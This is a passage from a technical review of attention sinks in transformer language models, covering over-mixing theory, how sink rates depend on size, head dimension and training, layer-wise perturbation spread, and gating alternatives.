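where $A_u$ is even attention over all tokens up to the current one. At $\lambda = 0$ each token attends only to itself, at $\lambda = 1$ attention is even, and values in between are blends. Súkeník and colleagues assume that each $Z_i$ is a common average plus a random deviation, and that these deviations are equally variable for all tokens and equally related for all pairs. They measure similarity by an approximation of the average cosine similarity between tokens.

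Their Theorem 5.1 uses two quantities that describe what $W$ does to the difference between two tokens:

$$a = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z_i - Z_j)^\top W (Z_i - Z_j)\big], \qquad b = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert W(Z_i - Z_j)\rVert^2\big].$$

If $a$ is positive, $W$ on average turns a difference between tokens into a vector that points roughly the same way. If $a$ is negative, it points roughly the opposite way. The quantity $b$ measures how large the resulting vector is and can't be negative. As long as the tokens' expected dot products are positive, which is typical in trained models, the theorem says:

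- if $\beta a > 0$, similarity always rises as attention becomes denser;
- if $\beta a + b < 0$, similarity always falls as attention becomes denser.

Between the two conditions, the theorem makes no general prediction.

The simplest case is a head that multiplies every vector by a number $w$. Let $\beta = 1$, and let the common average and the individual deviation be equally long, so that two tokens have a similarity of 0.5. Uniform attention then adds half of the common average to every token if $w = 0.5$, and subtracts half of it if $w = -0.5$. The individual deviations don't change in either case.

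The theorem doesn't cover sinks, but this example is easy to extend to them. Súkeník and colleagues note that a sink with a value of zero only scales down what uniform attention would add. The similarities below are for tokens late in a long text.

| What the head attends to | $w = 0.5$ | $w = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| The token itself | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The sink (0.8), the rest evenly | 0.55 | 0.45 |
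| All tokens evenly | 0.69 | 0.20 |

A sink keeps the tokens distinct in the first kind of head, but prevents the second kind from making them *more* distinct. So if sinks exist to prevent over-mixing, they should be useful mainly in heads of the first kind.

Súkeník and colleagues checked the conditions in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT2-XL. Roughly half of the heads met the first condition and few met the second. GPT2-XL had more heads that met the second condition than the other models did, but they were still a minority. The approximation was good, with an error of at most 0.1 in any head.

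Súkeník and colleagues also measured the similarities directly. In LLaMA3-8B, applying $W$ alone made the tokens less similar, but the heads' own attention patterns then left them slightly more similar than they had been at the start. When the researchers replaced those patterns with even attention, similarity rose much more. The other models behaved the same way, though the difference was smaller in GPT2-XL. On computer code, many of the GPT2-XL heads that met the first condition mixed tokens less with even attention than with their own patterns, but those patterns were already nearly even.

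In principle, a model could attend evenly to all tokens and still keep their representations distinct. Súkeník and colleagues proved this by constructing a matrix $W$ that turns each $Z_i$ into a multiple of $Z_i - Z_{i-1}$. When a head averages these differences over the first $i$ tokens, everything cancels except a multiple of $Z_i$, so only the length of each token's vector changes. But this $W$ depends on the text, and a trained model has to use the same $W$ for every text.

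These results make it more plausible that wide attention causes over-mixing in real models. They are less informative about sinks, because Súkeník and colleagues excluded sink patterns when they checked the theorem against individual heads, reasoning that such patterns are far from any blend of self-attention and even attention. It's also unclear how a head with a sink would attend without one. It might attend evenly, but it might also attend to the previous word, which would mix the tokens much less.

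### Longer texts and larger models

If sinks form to limit mixing, they should be stronger where tokens would otherwise mix more. Barbero and colleagues therefore predicted stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts and in larger models.

To test the first prediction, they trained models of about 120 million parameters with different context lengths (the number of tokens a model processes at once), each on 5 billion tokens in total. Models with a context of 128 tokens had essentially no sinks after training. Models with longer contexts had more sinks, up to a point where the rate levelled off, and developed them faster during training. All the models reached a similar loss.

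The prediction was correct, but it doesn't follow from the theorem on path weights. In each layer, a token's attention weights sum to 1 however long the text is, so a longer text spreads that total over more tokens. With even attention and two layers, the path weight from token 2 to the last token is 0.66 in a text of 5 tokens and 0.06 in a text of 100. Going by the bound, changing one typical word should matter less in a longer text, so there would be less need for a sink.

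A better reason is that attention gets less sharp as texts grow. Barbero and colleagues cite a proof by Veličković and others that this is unavoidable in sufficiently long texts, because the differences between a head's scores are limited. A token that scores 6.8 higher than each of 100 others gets 90% of the weight, but with 10,000 others it gets only 8%. A head that focuses on one word in a short text may therefore average over almost everything in a long one. The same dilution affects the sink, so training on longer texts has to give the sink higher scores to keep its share. Sinks are usually measured on short texts, where these higher scores will make them look especially strong.

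To test the second prediction, Barbero and colleagues compared the three Llama 3.1 models, using a threshold of 0.8 and the first 64 tokens of 170 texts. The last column below follows from their figures.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Sink rate | Heads per layer without a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 32 | 45.97% | 17 |
| 70B | 80 | 64 | 73.49% | 17 |
| 405B | 126 | 128 | 78.29% | 28 |

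The rate rises with size, as they predicted. They argue that a deeper model has more opportunities to over-mix, so it must keep more of its heads inactive. But the last column shows that the 70B model has twice as many heads per layer as the 8B model and the same number without a strong sink. Another possible explanation is therefore that a layer can use only a limited number of heads on a typical text, and the rest are inactive because they aren't needed. We can't separate these explanations with only three models, in which depth, width and the number of heads all grow together.

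### Head size and the optimiser

Sun and colleagues changed one setting at a time when training their 7B models, which makes causes easier to identify than comparing finished models does. Head dimension, the number of coordinates in each query and key, had the clearest effect. They varied it first with 32 heads throughout, then with fewer heads as the heads got larger, to keep the total at 4,096 coordinates. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

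| Head dimension | Sink rate, 32 heads | Perplexity | Sink rate, fixed total | Perplexity | Heads with fixed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.3 | 11.0% | 10.7 | 512 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 10.8 | 30.8% | 10.4 | 256 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 10.5 | 41.1% | 10.3 | 128 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 10.3 | 44.1% | 10.2 | 64 |
| 128 | 46.0% | 10.1 | 46.0% | 10.1 | 32 |
| 256 | not tested | not tested | 52.1% | 10.1 | 16 |

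Sun and colleagues explain this geometrically. For a sink to form, its key has to match most tokens' queries much better than ordinary keys do. This is easier if the sink's key has a direction of its own, and 8 coordinates leave little room for one.

The over-mixing account does not easily explain the columns with a fixed total. The models in these columns have the same depth and read texts of the same length. The bound adds up the attention weights of all heads, so a model with 512 heads per layer should be at much greater risk of over-mixing than one with 16, but the 512-head model has the fewest sinks.

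The account could still hold if small heads would benefit from sinks but can't form them. The slightly worse perplexity of the models with small heads fits this possibility, but it also fits the simpler explanation that small heads are worse at finding relevant words. Measuring how similar the tokens become in the model with 512 heads would help to decide between the two, because the tokens should be unusually alike if small heads need sinks and can't form them.

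Head dimension can't explain the trend in Llama 3.1, though, since all three models use 128.

Sink formation also depends on how a model is trained. Gu and colleagues reported that sinks appear only after effective training on enough data, that they are weaker with small learning rates, and that weight decay encourages them. (The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and weight decay continually pulls the weights towards zero.) Sun and colleagues confirmed this at a larger scale. Raising the learning rate from 0.000075 to 0.0006 increased the sink rate from 18.6% to 51.5%, but doubling the learning rate to 0.0012 lowered the sink rate to 39.2%. The sink rate was 46.0% with weight decay and 33.8% without it. Training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion raised it to 63.3%.

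In most of these comparisons, the better-trained model had more sinks, and Sun and colleagues call the sink rate a proxy for the health of the optimisation. In at least one clear exception, keeping the learning rate high to the end of training raised the sink rate to 56.8% but worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7.

This may also explain the results on size and length. If sinks take a long time to develop, anything that speeds them up will look like a cause of sinks when training stops early. Barbero and colleagues trained their small models on only 5 billion tokens, and they suspect that longer training would have sharpened the sinks. The model with a context of 128 tokens might have developed sinks with more training.

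### Do sinks help heads to look nearby?

Sun and colleagues propose that sinks form because many predictions depend mainly on the last few tokens. They observed that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens. Softmax makes such a head also collect a little from hundreds of distant tokens, and the sink reduces what those tokens contribute.

To test this, they varied which positions counted in the training loss. In some models, every position up to a maximum counted. In others, the loss ignored the first 1,023 or 2,047 positions, so the model was trained only on predictions that followed a long stretch of text.

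| Positions that count in the loss | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The first three rows look very different from Barbero and colleagues' results. A sixteenfold increase in maximum length hardly changed the sink rate, and even the model limited to 256 tokens had many sinks. The two experiments don't strictly contradict each other, because 256 tokens may be just long enough for sinks to form, and Sun and colleagues' models were about 60 times larger and were trained on 20 times as much text. But together they suggest that length affects sinks only in short contexts, small models or early training.

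The last four rows seem to be even stronger evidence against the over-mixing account. If that account were right, models that only make predictions from long texts should need sinks the most, but these models had very few. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks are a by-product of training on short contexts.

This conclusion has a serious problem. Sun and colleagues measured all sink rates on inputs of 64 tokens. In the last four models, predictions at those positions never counted in the loss, so little in training shaped how these tokens distribute their attention. Tokens at position 3,000, where predictions did count, might attend strongly to a sink even if the first 64 tokens do not. The activations hint that this happens, because massive activations usually accompany sinks, and in three of the four models the activations were eight to eleven times as large as in the standard model. Measuring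 the attention of tokens late in a long text would show whether they do attend to a sink, and it requires no new training.

Even if the short-range account is correct, it overlaps with the over-mixing account, because a head that ignores distant words also limits mixing. The two accounts give different reasons why this is useful, and both could be true of the same head. Sun and colleagues say that distant words are often irrelevant to the next word, while Barbero and colleagues say that mixing them in would make the tokens' representations too similar for later layers to use.

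### What can size and length show about purpose?

Barbero and colleagues reason that sinks "must provide an important mechanism" for processing text, because they are widespread and emerge in training without being deliberately built in. This is a reasonable first guess, but common features can also be side effects. For example, massive activations are just as widespread, and Sun and colleagues largely removed them by changing the normalisation, without making predictions worse.

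Training changes a model's weights only in ways that lower its loss, at least approximately. So for sinks to form *in order to* limit mixing, too much mixing has to raise the loss, and training has to strengthen sinks because they reduce it. A correlation between sinks and model size or text length doesn't test either condition. The same correlation would appear if larger models had more idle heads, or if longer texts made it harder for a head to add nothing because there are more irrelevant words to outweigh. In the second case, sinks would still reduce mixing, but as a side effect of switching heads off.

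The failed or uncertain predictions are more informative than the successful ones. Several accounts predict more sinks in larger models, so finding them doesn't favour any one of these accounts. Only the over-mixing account suggests that 512 small heads need more protection than 16 large ones. The result was the opposite, although small heads may simply be unable to form sinks.

A more direct test would change the amount of mixing while keeping size and length the same. For example, one could train otherwise identical models that vary the weight of the residual stream relative to the attention output. If sinks form to limit mixing, they should be weaker in models with a stronger residual stream, because tokens in those models already keep more of their own content. One could also save checkpoints during training and check whether sinks grow in the layers where tokens have become most alike.

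The easiest test would apply Súkeník and colleagues' two conditions to existing models. Their quantities $a$ and $b$ depend on a head's value and output matrices and on the token vectors, but not on where the head attends, so one can compute them for heads with sinks too. If sinks form to prevent over-mixing, they should be more common in heads where dense attention would make tokens more alike than in heads where it would make them less alike. If they are equally common in both, the heads probably have sinks for some other reason. Heads where dense attention would make tokens less alike are rare, so the comparison would have to combine several models. GPT2-XL has the most of these heads and would be a good place to start.

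## At which layers do changes spread, and at which do sinks hold them back?

A change to one word can spread fairly freely in the first layers, before sinks form. Once sinks take most of the attention, usually within the first fifth of the network, they slow further spread but can't undo the spread that has already happened. Measurements of attention support this, but layer-by-layer comparisons of clean and corrupted prompts neither confirm nor refute it, mainly because they don't separate the edited tokens from the others.

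### Mix, compress, refine

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) divides a language model's layers into three phases. In roughly the first 20% of layers, heads spread their attention widely and tokens exchange a lot of information. From 20% to 85%, most heads attend mainly to a sink. In the last 15%, attention becomes local, and many heads attend to the current token or the one before it.

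Their mixing score measures how widely a head spreads its attention. It is the average entropy of the attention weights over the $T$ tokens of a text:

$$\text{mixing score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} H_i, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij}.$$

$H_i$ is zero if token $i$ gives all its attention to one token, and reaches its maximum, $\log i$, if it spreads its attention evenly over all tokens up to and including itself. For 100 tokens that maximum is 4.6, but the reported scores are all below 1. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues presumably divided by the maximum, though the formula doesn't include this step.

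In most models the score starts at 0.7–0.75 and drops abruptly to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers. For comparison, a head that gives 0.8 of its attention to a sink and spreads the rest evenly over 99 other tokens would score 0.31. But a low score doesn't prove that tokens have stopped exchanging information, since a head that always attends to the previous token scores zero and still passes on all the information it reads from that token.

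The sink rate shows that the drop comes from sinks. In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, this rate rose at about the layer where the bos token developed massive activations. The team used 7,500 school maths problems and found similar results on code and web text. They tested three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters on only one prompt. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports the same three phases in a separately trained transformer.

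"Compress" here means that a single direction dominates the matrix of all token representations in the middle phase. If $M$ is the squared length of the bos vector and $R$ is the sum of the other vectors' squared lengths, that direction accounts for at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared length. With 199 word vectors of length 1 and a bos vector of length 100, this is 98%, however different the word vectors are from one another. The compression therefore follows from one very long vector and doesn't show that the word vectors have become alike.

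### How long does the first phase last?

The 20% figure is the highest that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed. In some models, the mixing phase lasts only one layer. Yang and Song recorded the first layer at which at least half the heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention, averaged over later tokens.

| Model | Where sinks first form |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Present at the first layer measured |
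| Qwen2.5 7B | Usually near layer 4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Layer 3 in 10 prompts, layer 7 in 40 |
| GLM-Z1 32B | Between layers 6 and 16, depending on the prompt |
| Qwen3.6 27B | No fixed layer |

Qwen3.6 doesn't fit the three phases at all. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, and its sinks appear and disappear across layers. With 256-token texts, 11 of 50 prompts had a sink at layer 15, none at layer 19, 11 at layer 47 and none at layer 51.

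Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues say that the layer where the middle phase begins is fixed for each model, whatever the input. The Qwen3 8B results for 64-token texts qualify this claim, but with 256 tokens, sinks formed at layer 7 in 499 of 500 texts. Editing a short prompt might therefore move the start of the sink phase by four layers, which would change how far the edit can spread. Yang and Song compared different prompts rather than edited versions of the same one, so their results don't show how often this happens.

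Qwen3 8B also complicates the explanation for the phases. By a strict criterion, its massive activations appeared at layer 6 in all 50 short prompts, three layers after the early sinks had formed, so something else must have caused those sinks.

### Removing the sink in LLaMA3 8B

In LLaMA3 8B, the massive activations on the bos token come from the first feed-forward block. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed that block's output at the bos token only, so the token kept its embedding and whatever the attention block had added:

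$$x^{(1)}_{\text{bos}} = x^{(0)}_{\text{bos}} + \text{Attn}^{(0)}(x_{\text{bos}}).$$

Normally, 85% to 100% of the heads in a layer pass the threshold of 0.3. After the intervention, the sink rate was zero in every layer, and the bos vector was at most twice as long as the other tokens' vectors.

This is a better way to study perturbations than deleting the bos token, because the input stays the same. But nobody appears to have measured how far the effect of editing a word spreads in the altered model. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also don't report the altered model's loss, so a wider spread could result from general damage to the model, as it could in Gemma without bos.

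For such a test, Qwen2 7B would be more informative than LLaMA3 8B. In Qwen2 7B, massive activations build up in layers 3 and 4, and removing both layers' contributions prevents them. Word representations would be identical in the normal and altered models through the first few layers, so any difference in spread would have to arise in later layers, where sinks are normally present. In LLaMA3 8B, the two versions differ almost from the start, so there are hardly any early layers to compare.

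Other interventions weaken the sink without removing it, which is what the test suggested for Gemma requires. In Pythia 410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues capped the largest coordinates of the bos vector at different values. Sinks generally weakened as they lowered the cap, though not smoothly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes another intervention that makes sinks much less dominant without eliminating them.

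### What has already spread stays

A head that attends to a sink adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so it also cancels almost nothing already there. If the effect of a changed word has reached "closed" by layer 4 and every later layer adds nothing, that effect would persist to the output.

In the earlier example with five tokens, the path weights from token 2 to token 5 over eight layers sum to 37 with even attention and 1.4 with a sink in every layer. If the first two layers attend evenly and the sink appears in the third, the sum is 3.3. The sink then lowers the limit by a factor of 11 instead of 26, because the first two layers have already spread the change to every later token. Even if all heads after layer 2 added nothing, the sum would still be 0.66.

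Strong sinks in the middle layers are therefore not enough to make the bound small. Sinks could limit nearly all of the spread in a model like LLaMA3 8B, where the mixing phase is very short, but they would limit less of it in GLM-Z1, where they may form as late as layer 16.

### The middle layers still exchange information

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe mixing in the middle phase as "halted", which is too strong. With a threshold of 0.3, a head can count towards the 95% sink rate and still give most of its attention to ordinary words. Experiments that block or corrupt particular routes show that some of this attention matters.

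Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) replaced the representations of earlier tokens with random vectors at one layer in four language models (*Attend First, Consolidate Later*). This often had little effect on performance on their four tasks when done in the last 30% to 50% of layers, but could reduce performance to chance when done earlier. So later tokens still depend on earlier ones well beyond the first fifth of the network, though perhaps only up to the middle or somewhat past it.

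*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines trigger words that make a 32-layer model switch to another language. Erasing the trigger words' keys and values one layer at a time had the strongest effects at layer 0 and at layer 17, which is in the middle of the supposed sink phase. Similarly, *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found that GPT-2 gave lower probabilities to correct facts when the last token couldn't attend to the subject of the sentence in the layers somewhat past the middle of the model.

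These results are compatible with sinks holding back most changes. A few heads can copy information from a relevant word while the rest attend to the sink, as in the earlier comparison of 28 sink heads with 4 active ones. So an edit to the subject of a sentence or a trigger word may have a second chance to spread in the middle layers, while replacing an unimportant adjective with a synonym may not.

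*Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that at every layer, attention can amplify some perturbation, because the norm of its Jacobian over the whole text always exceeds 1. Like the Lipschitz constants discussed earlier, this norm describes only the worst perturbation, so we can infer little from it about changes to ordinary words.

### How clean and corrupted prompts diverge

If sinks hold changes back, the difference between a clean and a corrupted prompt should grow mainly in the early layers. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, measured this difference at every layer of five models. They corrupted school maths problems with typos, scanning errors, stray spaces, wrong capitals, homophones and speech-like spellings. At each layer $\ell$, they averaged the representations of all tokens and compared the averages:

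$$\text{divergence}(\ell) = 1 - \cos\big(\bar h^{(\ell)}_{\text{clean}},\, \bar h^{(\ell)}_{\text{corrupted}}\big).$$

In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2 9B, the divergence was largest near the input, and 21% to 60% of it had disappeared by the last layer, a pattern Labiosa and colleagues call spike-and-suppress. In Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the divergence started small and built up towards the output, which they call late accumulation. For homophones, however, 35% to 40% of the initial divergence disappeared even in these three models.

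Late accumulation was stronger in larger models. The average divergence in the last third of the layers, divided by that in the first third, was 1.59 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, 2.90 in the 7B model and 4.10 in the 14B model. Two Llama models showed the same trend, with 2.08 at 1B and 5.29 at 8B. Larger Llama models also have more heads with strong sinks, so at first sight the sinks seem to do little to contain the corruption.

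### Do the two regimes match the three phases?

The two papers' findings don't match well. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the same sequence of phases in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but Labiosa and colleagues put Gemma in one group and Llama and Qwen in the other. A sink phase from 20% to 85% of the model's depth also doesn't obviously explain why divergence would build up towards the output.

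But the divergence doesn't measure spread between tokens. Its average includes the corrupted words themselves, so it can grow even if no other token changes. For example, a feed-forward block may react differently to a misspelled word, and this alone would change the average.

Massive activations may distort the measure even more. If the average includes the first token, as the description suggests, that token can dominate the average throughout the middle layers. Suppose 199 words have vectors of length 1 whose average has length 0.5, and a corruption shifts that average by a tenth of its length, at right angles to its original direction. Without the first token, the divergence is 0.005. Adding an unchanged first token at right angles to the average reduces the divergence to 0.0025 if the token has length 100, and to 0.00005 if it has length 1,000, even though the words have changed by the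 same amount.

Such a distortion could produce much of the published pattern. In Qwen2.5 7B, the divergence spikes briefly in layers 0 to 3, falls just as sinks form near layer 4, and rises again in layers 20 to 28. The fall could occur because sinks contain the change, or only because the first token begins to dominate the average. Towards the end of the network, the other tokens' vectors grow until they are closer in length to the first token's, so the divergence would rise even if the perturbation had not changed the words any further.

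Measurements at individual tokens suggest the distortion is real. In *Latent Undertow*, a typo rotated the representation of the affected token by 43° to 56° on average, with no systematic trend across depth. The effect on later tokens also faded in much the same way at layers 8, 16, 24 and 31 of Llama-3.1 8B. If corruption accumulated strongly in the later layers of Llama models, some trend should have been visible. The comparison isn't exact, because *Latent Undertow* used single typos and Labiosa and colleagues corrupted 5% or more of the characters or words.

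One could easily recompute the divergence without the first token, and separately for edited and unedited words. As a related precaution, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, removed the five coordinates that varied most before comparing clean and corrupted representations in GPT-2, so that a few extreme values couldn't determine the result. They also point out that a misspelled word may split into a different number of tokens, a problem that affects most typos and leaves later positions in the two texts misaligned.

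### Why the most changed layers aren't the cause of failures

Labiosa and colleagues also used activation patching to investigate which layers were responsible when corruption turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They ran the corrupted prompt but replaced the representation at one layer with the one from the clean prompt. If the answer became correct again, they counted that layer as causally important.

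Patching worked best in early layers, peaking at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3 8B. The divergence tended to be lower where patching worked better, with rank correlations of −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3 8B. Neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation rests on only about three to five independent observations, but the direction is clear in both models.

The result for Phi-3.5 is hard to reconcile with its regime, because if divergence and patching success were both highest in the early layers, they should correlate positively. The spike may be confined to roughly the first layer, with divergence then dropping sharply and rising again. In that case, Phi-3.5 would differ from the late-accumulation models mainly near the input.

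The order of computation explains much of the disagreement. Restoring a clean representation at layer 1 lets every later layer work from clean input. By layer 30, the corruption has already affected the keys and values of 30 layers. Patching there doesn't repair them, and the model will keep attending to them as it writes its answer. A large divergence in the late layers therefore mostly results from earlier corruption.

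The link between divergence and wrong answers is clearest in the late layers. In Phi-3.5, prompts that led to wrong answers diverged no more than the others in layers 0 to 14 for most kinds of corruption. A difference emerged around layer 20 and peaked at about half a standard deviation in layers 28 to 32.

A larger divergence does not always mean more wrong answers, either. With three other kinds of typing error, the final divergence was 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama-3 8B and 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers, while Phi-3.5 kept only 60% to 72%.

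Labiosa and colleagues trained small adapters, sets of extra weights in up to five neighbouring layers, to correct the effects of corrupted prompts. Even on clean prompts, an adapter's side effects persisted through every later layer, and their total was largest for adapters near the input. In Qwen2.5 7B, an adapter in layers 8 to 11 lowered accuracy on corrupted prompts by 7.8 percentage points, while one in the last four layers raised it by 0.3. The sinks in these models' middle layers evidently don't restore a representation that has already changed.

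### What later layers do to a change

A change can keep its size and still lose its effect. For example, *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) replaced the last token's representation at layer 26 of Qwen-2.5-3B with a random vector. By the last layer, the distance from the original run's vector had grown from 122 to 467, but the length of that original vector had also grown, from 86 to 309. Relative to that length, the change rose only from 1.41 to 1.51, so the later layers neither removed it nor amplified it much.

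Yang and Song tracked much smaller changes. Their edits to the singular values affected all tokens at once and moved the representations by about 2.5% of their total size. To see what a layer does to such an edit, they made the edit one or two layers earlier and compared the result with the same edit made directly at the later layer.

| Model | Edit made at layer | Compared at layer | Size on arrival | Size of direct edit | Cosine similarity |
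|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 9 | 10 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.81 |
| GPT-OSS | 8 | 10 | 3.5% | 2.5% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.84% | 2.51% | 0.18 |

The early edits arrived slightly larger than the direct ones but pointed in a different direction. In GPT-OSS, their effect on the sink at layer 11 was much weaker or even reversed. Yang and Song conclude that the layers in between rotated the change. But the directions may have partly differed from the start, because the same adjustment to the singular values moves the tokens in somewhat different directions at different layers. Following one edit from layer to layer would show how much it rotates.

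Changes can also affect the sinks themselves. In Qwen2.5, Yang and Song shifted the singular values after layer 1 by 5%, either towards those of prompts that were about to form a sink or in the opposite direction. Surprisingly, attention to the first token in layer 2 was 0.021 lower with the shift towards sink-forming prompts than with the opposite shift, and it was lower in 48 of 50 prompts. The tokens' queries also matched the first token's key less closely. In GLM-Z1, a 10% edit changed later sink strength about three times as much as a 2.5% edit.

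Editing a word could have a similar but probably modest effect by changing the queries of later tokens. If a head's attention to the sink fell from 0.80 to 0.78, the share left for the words would rise by a tenth, from 0.20 to 0.22.

Yang and Song's appendix also includes an exploratory analysis of Jacobians, but it doesn't measure how strongly one token affects another. They used five Jacobian measurements to predict how the singular values change from layer to layer. These explained 66.5% of the variation, while a curve based only on the model and the layer's depth explained 84.6%. Combining the two explained 85.0%, so the Jacobian measurements added almost nothing to the curve's predictions.

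## Can a model limit the spread without a sink?

A model can in principle limit the spread without a sink, and a gate on each head's output looks like the most effective way. Adding a gate that can switch a head off removes nearly all attention sinks from a language model without making its predictions worse. Models therefore don't seem to need sinks, but they probably need some way to switch heads off. The main experiments measured attention and accuracy in gated models, but not how far the effect of editing a word spreads.

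### Other ways to block exchange between tokens

A sink limits spread by drawing attention away from ordinary tokens. A token can achieve much the same effect by attending to itself. Researchers call this diagonal attention because the weights lie on the diagonal of the attention matrix. The head then adds a transformed copy of the token's own vector, much as a feed-forward block would, and nothing from its neighbours.

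Value and output weights can also counteract mixing. Súkeník and colleagues showed that the right weights for a given text keep its tokens distinct even when attention is uniform. But the tokens can stay distinct while an edit to one still affects the others. If an edit changes token $i$ by $\delta$, a head with value-output matrix $W$ changes token $j$ by $\alpha_{ji} W\delta$ (with the attention weights held fixed). This is zero only if $W$ maps $\delta$ to zero, and a $W$ that did this for every possible edit would pass on no information.

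The remaining alternatives change the attention mechanism itself. Su and colleagues group most of them into gates, modified softmax functions and learnable attention biases.

GPT-OSS, a pair of open models from OpenAI, has a learned number $b$ in the softmax denominator of each head:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{w\le i}\exp(s_{iw})}.$$

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the extra term lets a head attend to no token. It acts like a sink whose value is exactly zero, which no edit can change. Every other layer in GPT-OSS restricts attention to a window of 128 tokens, so most tokens in a long text can't attend to a first-token sink there, but they can still use the extra term. Yang and Song's measurements suggest that GPT-OSS still forms a sink on a real token, so the extra term may not replace sinks completely.

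Gu and colleagues found that sinks almost disappear when a sigmoid computes each attention weight separately, without normalisation. But removing normalisation also removes the limit on the total weight. With softmax, the weights on 1,000 irrelevant words add up to at most 1, but with separate sigmoids they would add up to 10 if each were only 0.01.

A gate leaves softmax as it is and multiplies the head's result afterwards. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, use

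$$z'_j = z_j \odot \sigma(W_g\, x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is the normalised vector of the token that receives the result, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. With a gate of 0.1, a tenth of what the head has collected reaches the residual stream, wherever the head attends.

The table compares the mechanisms using the earlier example with five tokens and two layers. Depending on the mechanism, the sink, the token itself or the extra softmax term takes 0.8 of the attention, and the other available tokens share the rest evenly. The gated case applies a gate of 0.2 to even attention. The last column gives the effective weight of token 2 at token 5 in a single layer after an edit raises token 2's score by 4.

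| Mechanism | Path weight, token 2 to 5 | Path weight, token 1 to 5 | Weight after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (even attention) | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Sink at token 1 | 0.12 | 2.56 | 0.74 |
| Diagonal attention | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Extra softmax term | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Gate | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

All four mechanisms greatly reduce the path weight from token 2. Only the sink increases the path weight from token 1, although its small and nearly constant value vector should offset much of that increase in a real model.

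The last column shows how the gate differs from the other mechanisms. A sink competes with the edited word inside the softmax, so an edited word with a high enough score takes attention away from the sink. It can also take attention away from the extra term and from the token itself. Removing normalisation doesn't prevent this kind of change, because a sigmoid weight of 0.05 also rises to 0.74 when its score rises by 4. The gate acts after the softmax and depends only on the receiving token's vector, which an edit to an earlier word can't change in the first layer. In later layers that vector has changed, so the edit could open the gate. But a nearly closed gate reacts weakly to small changes, because the slope of the sigmoid is 0.10 at a gate value of 0.116, compared with 0.25 at a value of 0.5.

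### Why an ordinary softmax head needs a sink to output zero

Without a gate or a modified softmax, a head has few ways to add nothing. Súkeník and colleagues show in their Proposition 6.1 that, under certain conditions, the only way is to attend fully to a sink.

They consider a head that has to output zero at some tokens, which they call dormant, and copy the vector of an earlier token at others. The bos token has a value of zero. For a dormant token $t$, the output is then

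$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \alpha_{ts} W x_s = W\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{t} \alpha_{ts}\, x_s\Big) = 0,$$

where $x_0$, the bos token, has dropped out of the sum. A head could satisfy this without a sink if the values of several words cancelled, or if the dormant token attended to itself and had a value of zero. The proposition rules out both with two conditions.

One condition is that the head's outputs span as many dimensions as its inputs. This holds if the head may have to copy any part of any earlier vector to later tokens, because $W$ then can't erase a direction that ordinary tokens use, so the sum in brackets must itself be zero.

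The other condition is that the ordinary token vectors in each text are either linearly independent or all on the same side of some plane through the origin. If they are linearly independent, their weighted sum is zero only if every weight is zero. If they are on the same side, there is a direction $u$ with $u \cdot x_s > 0$ for all of them. The dot product of $u$ with the weighted sum is then a sum of nonnegative terms, which is zero only if every weight is zero. In both cases, if the weighted sum is zero, bos gets the entire weight of 1. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a trained head can only come close to this.

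Súkeník and colleagues checked the geometry in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, using 50 sequences from four collections of text and code. In the middle layers, every ordinary token vector had a negative cosine similarity with the bos vector, so all of them pointed away from it and were on the same side. This arrangement also makes it easy for any head to form a sink, because a single matrix can give bos a higher score than every other token.

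The proof also shows why the modified mechanisms work. A gate multiplies the whole sum by a factor that can be close to zero, whatever the attention weights are. Unnormalised attention and the extra softmax term let the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1, so they can all be small without a sink token to take up the rest.

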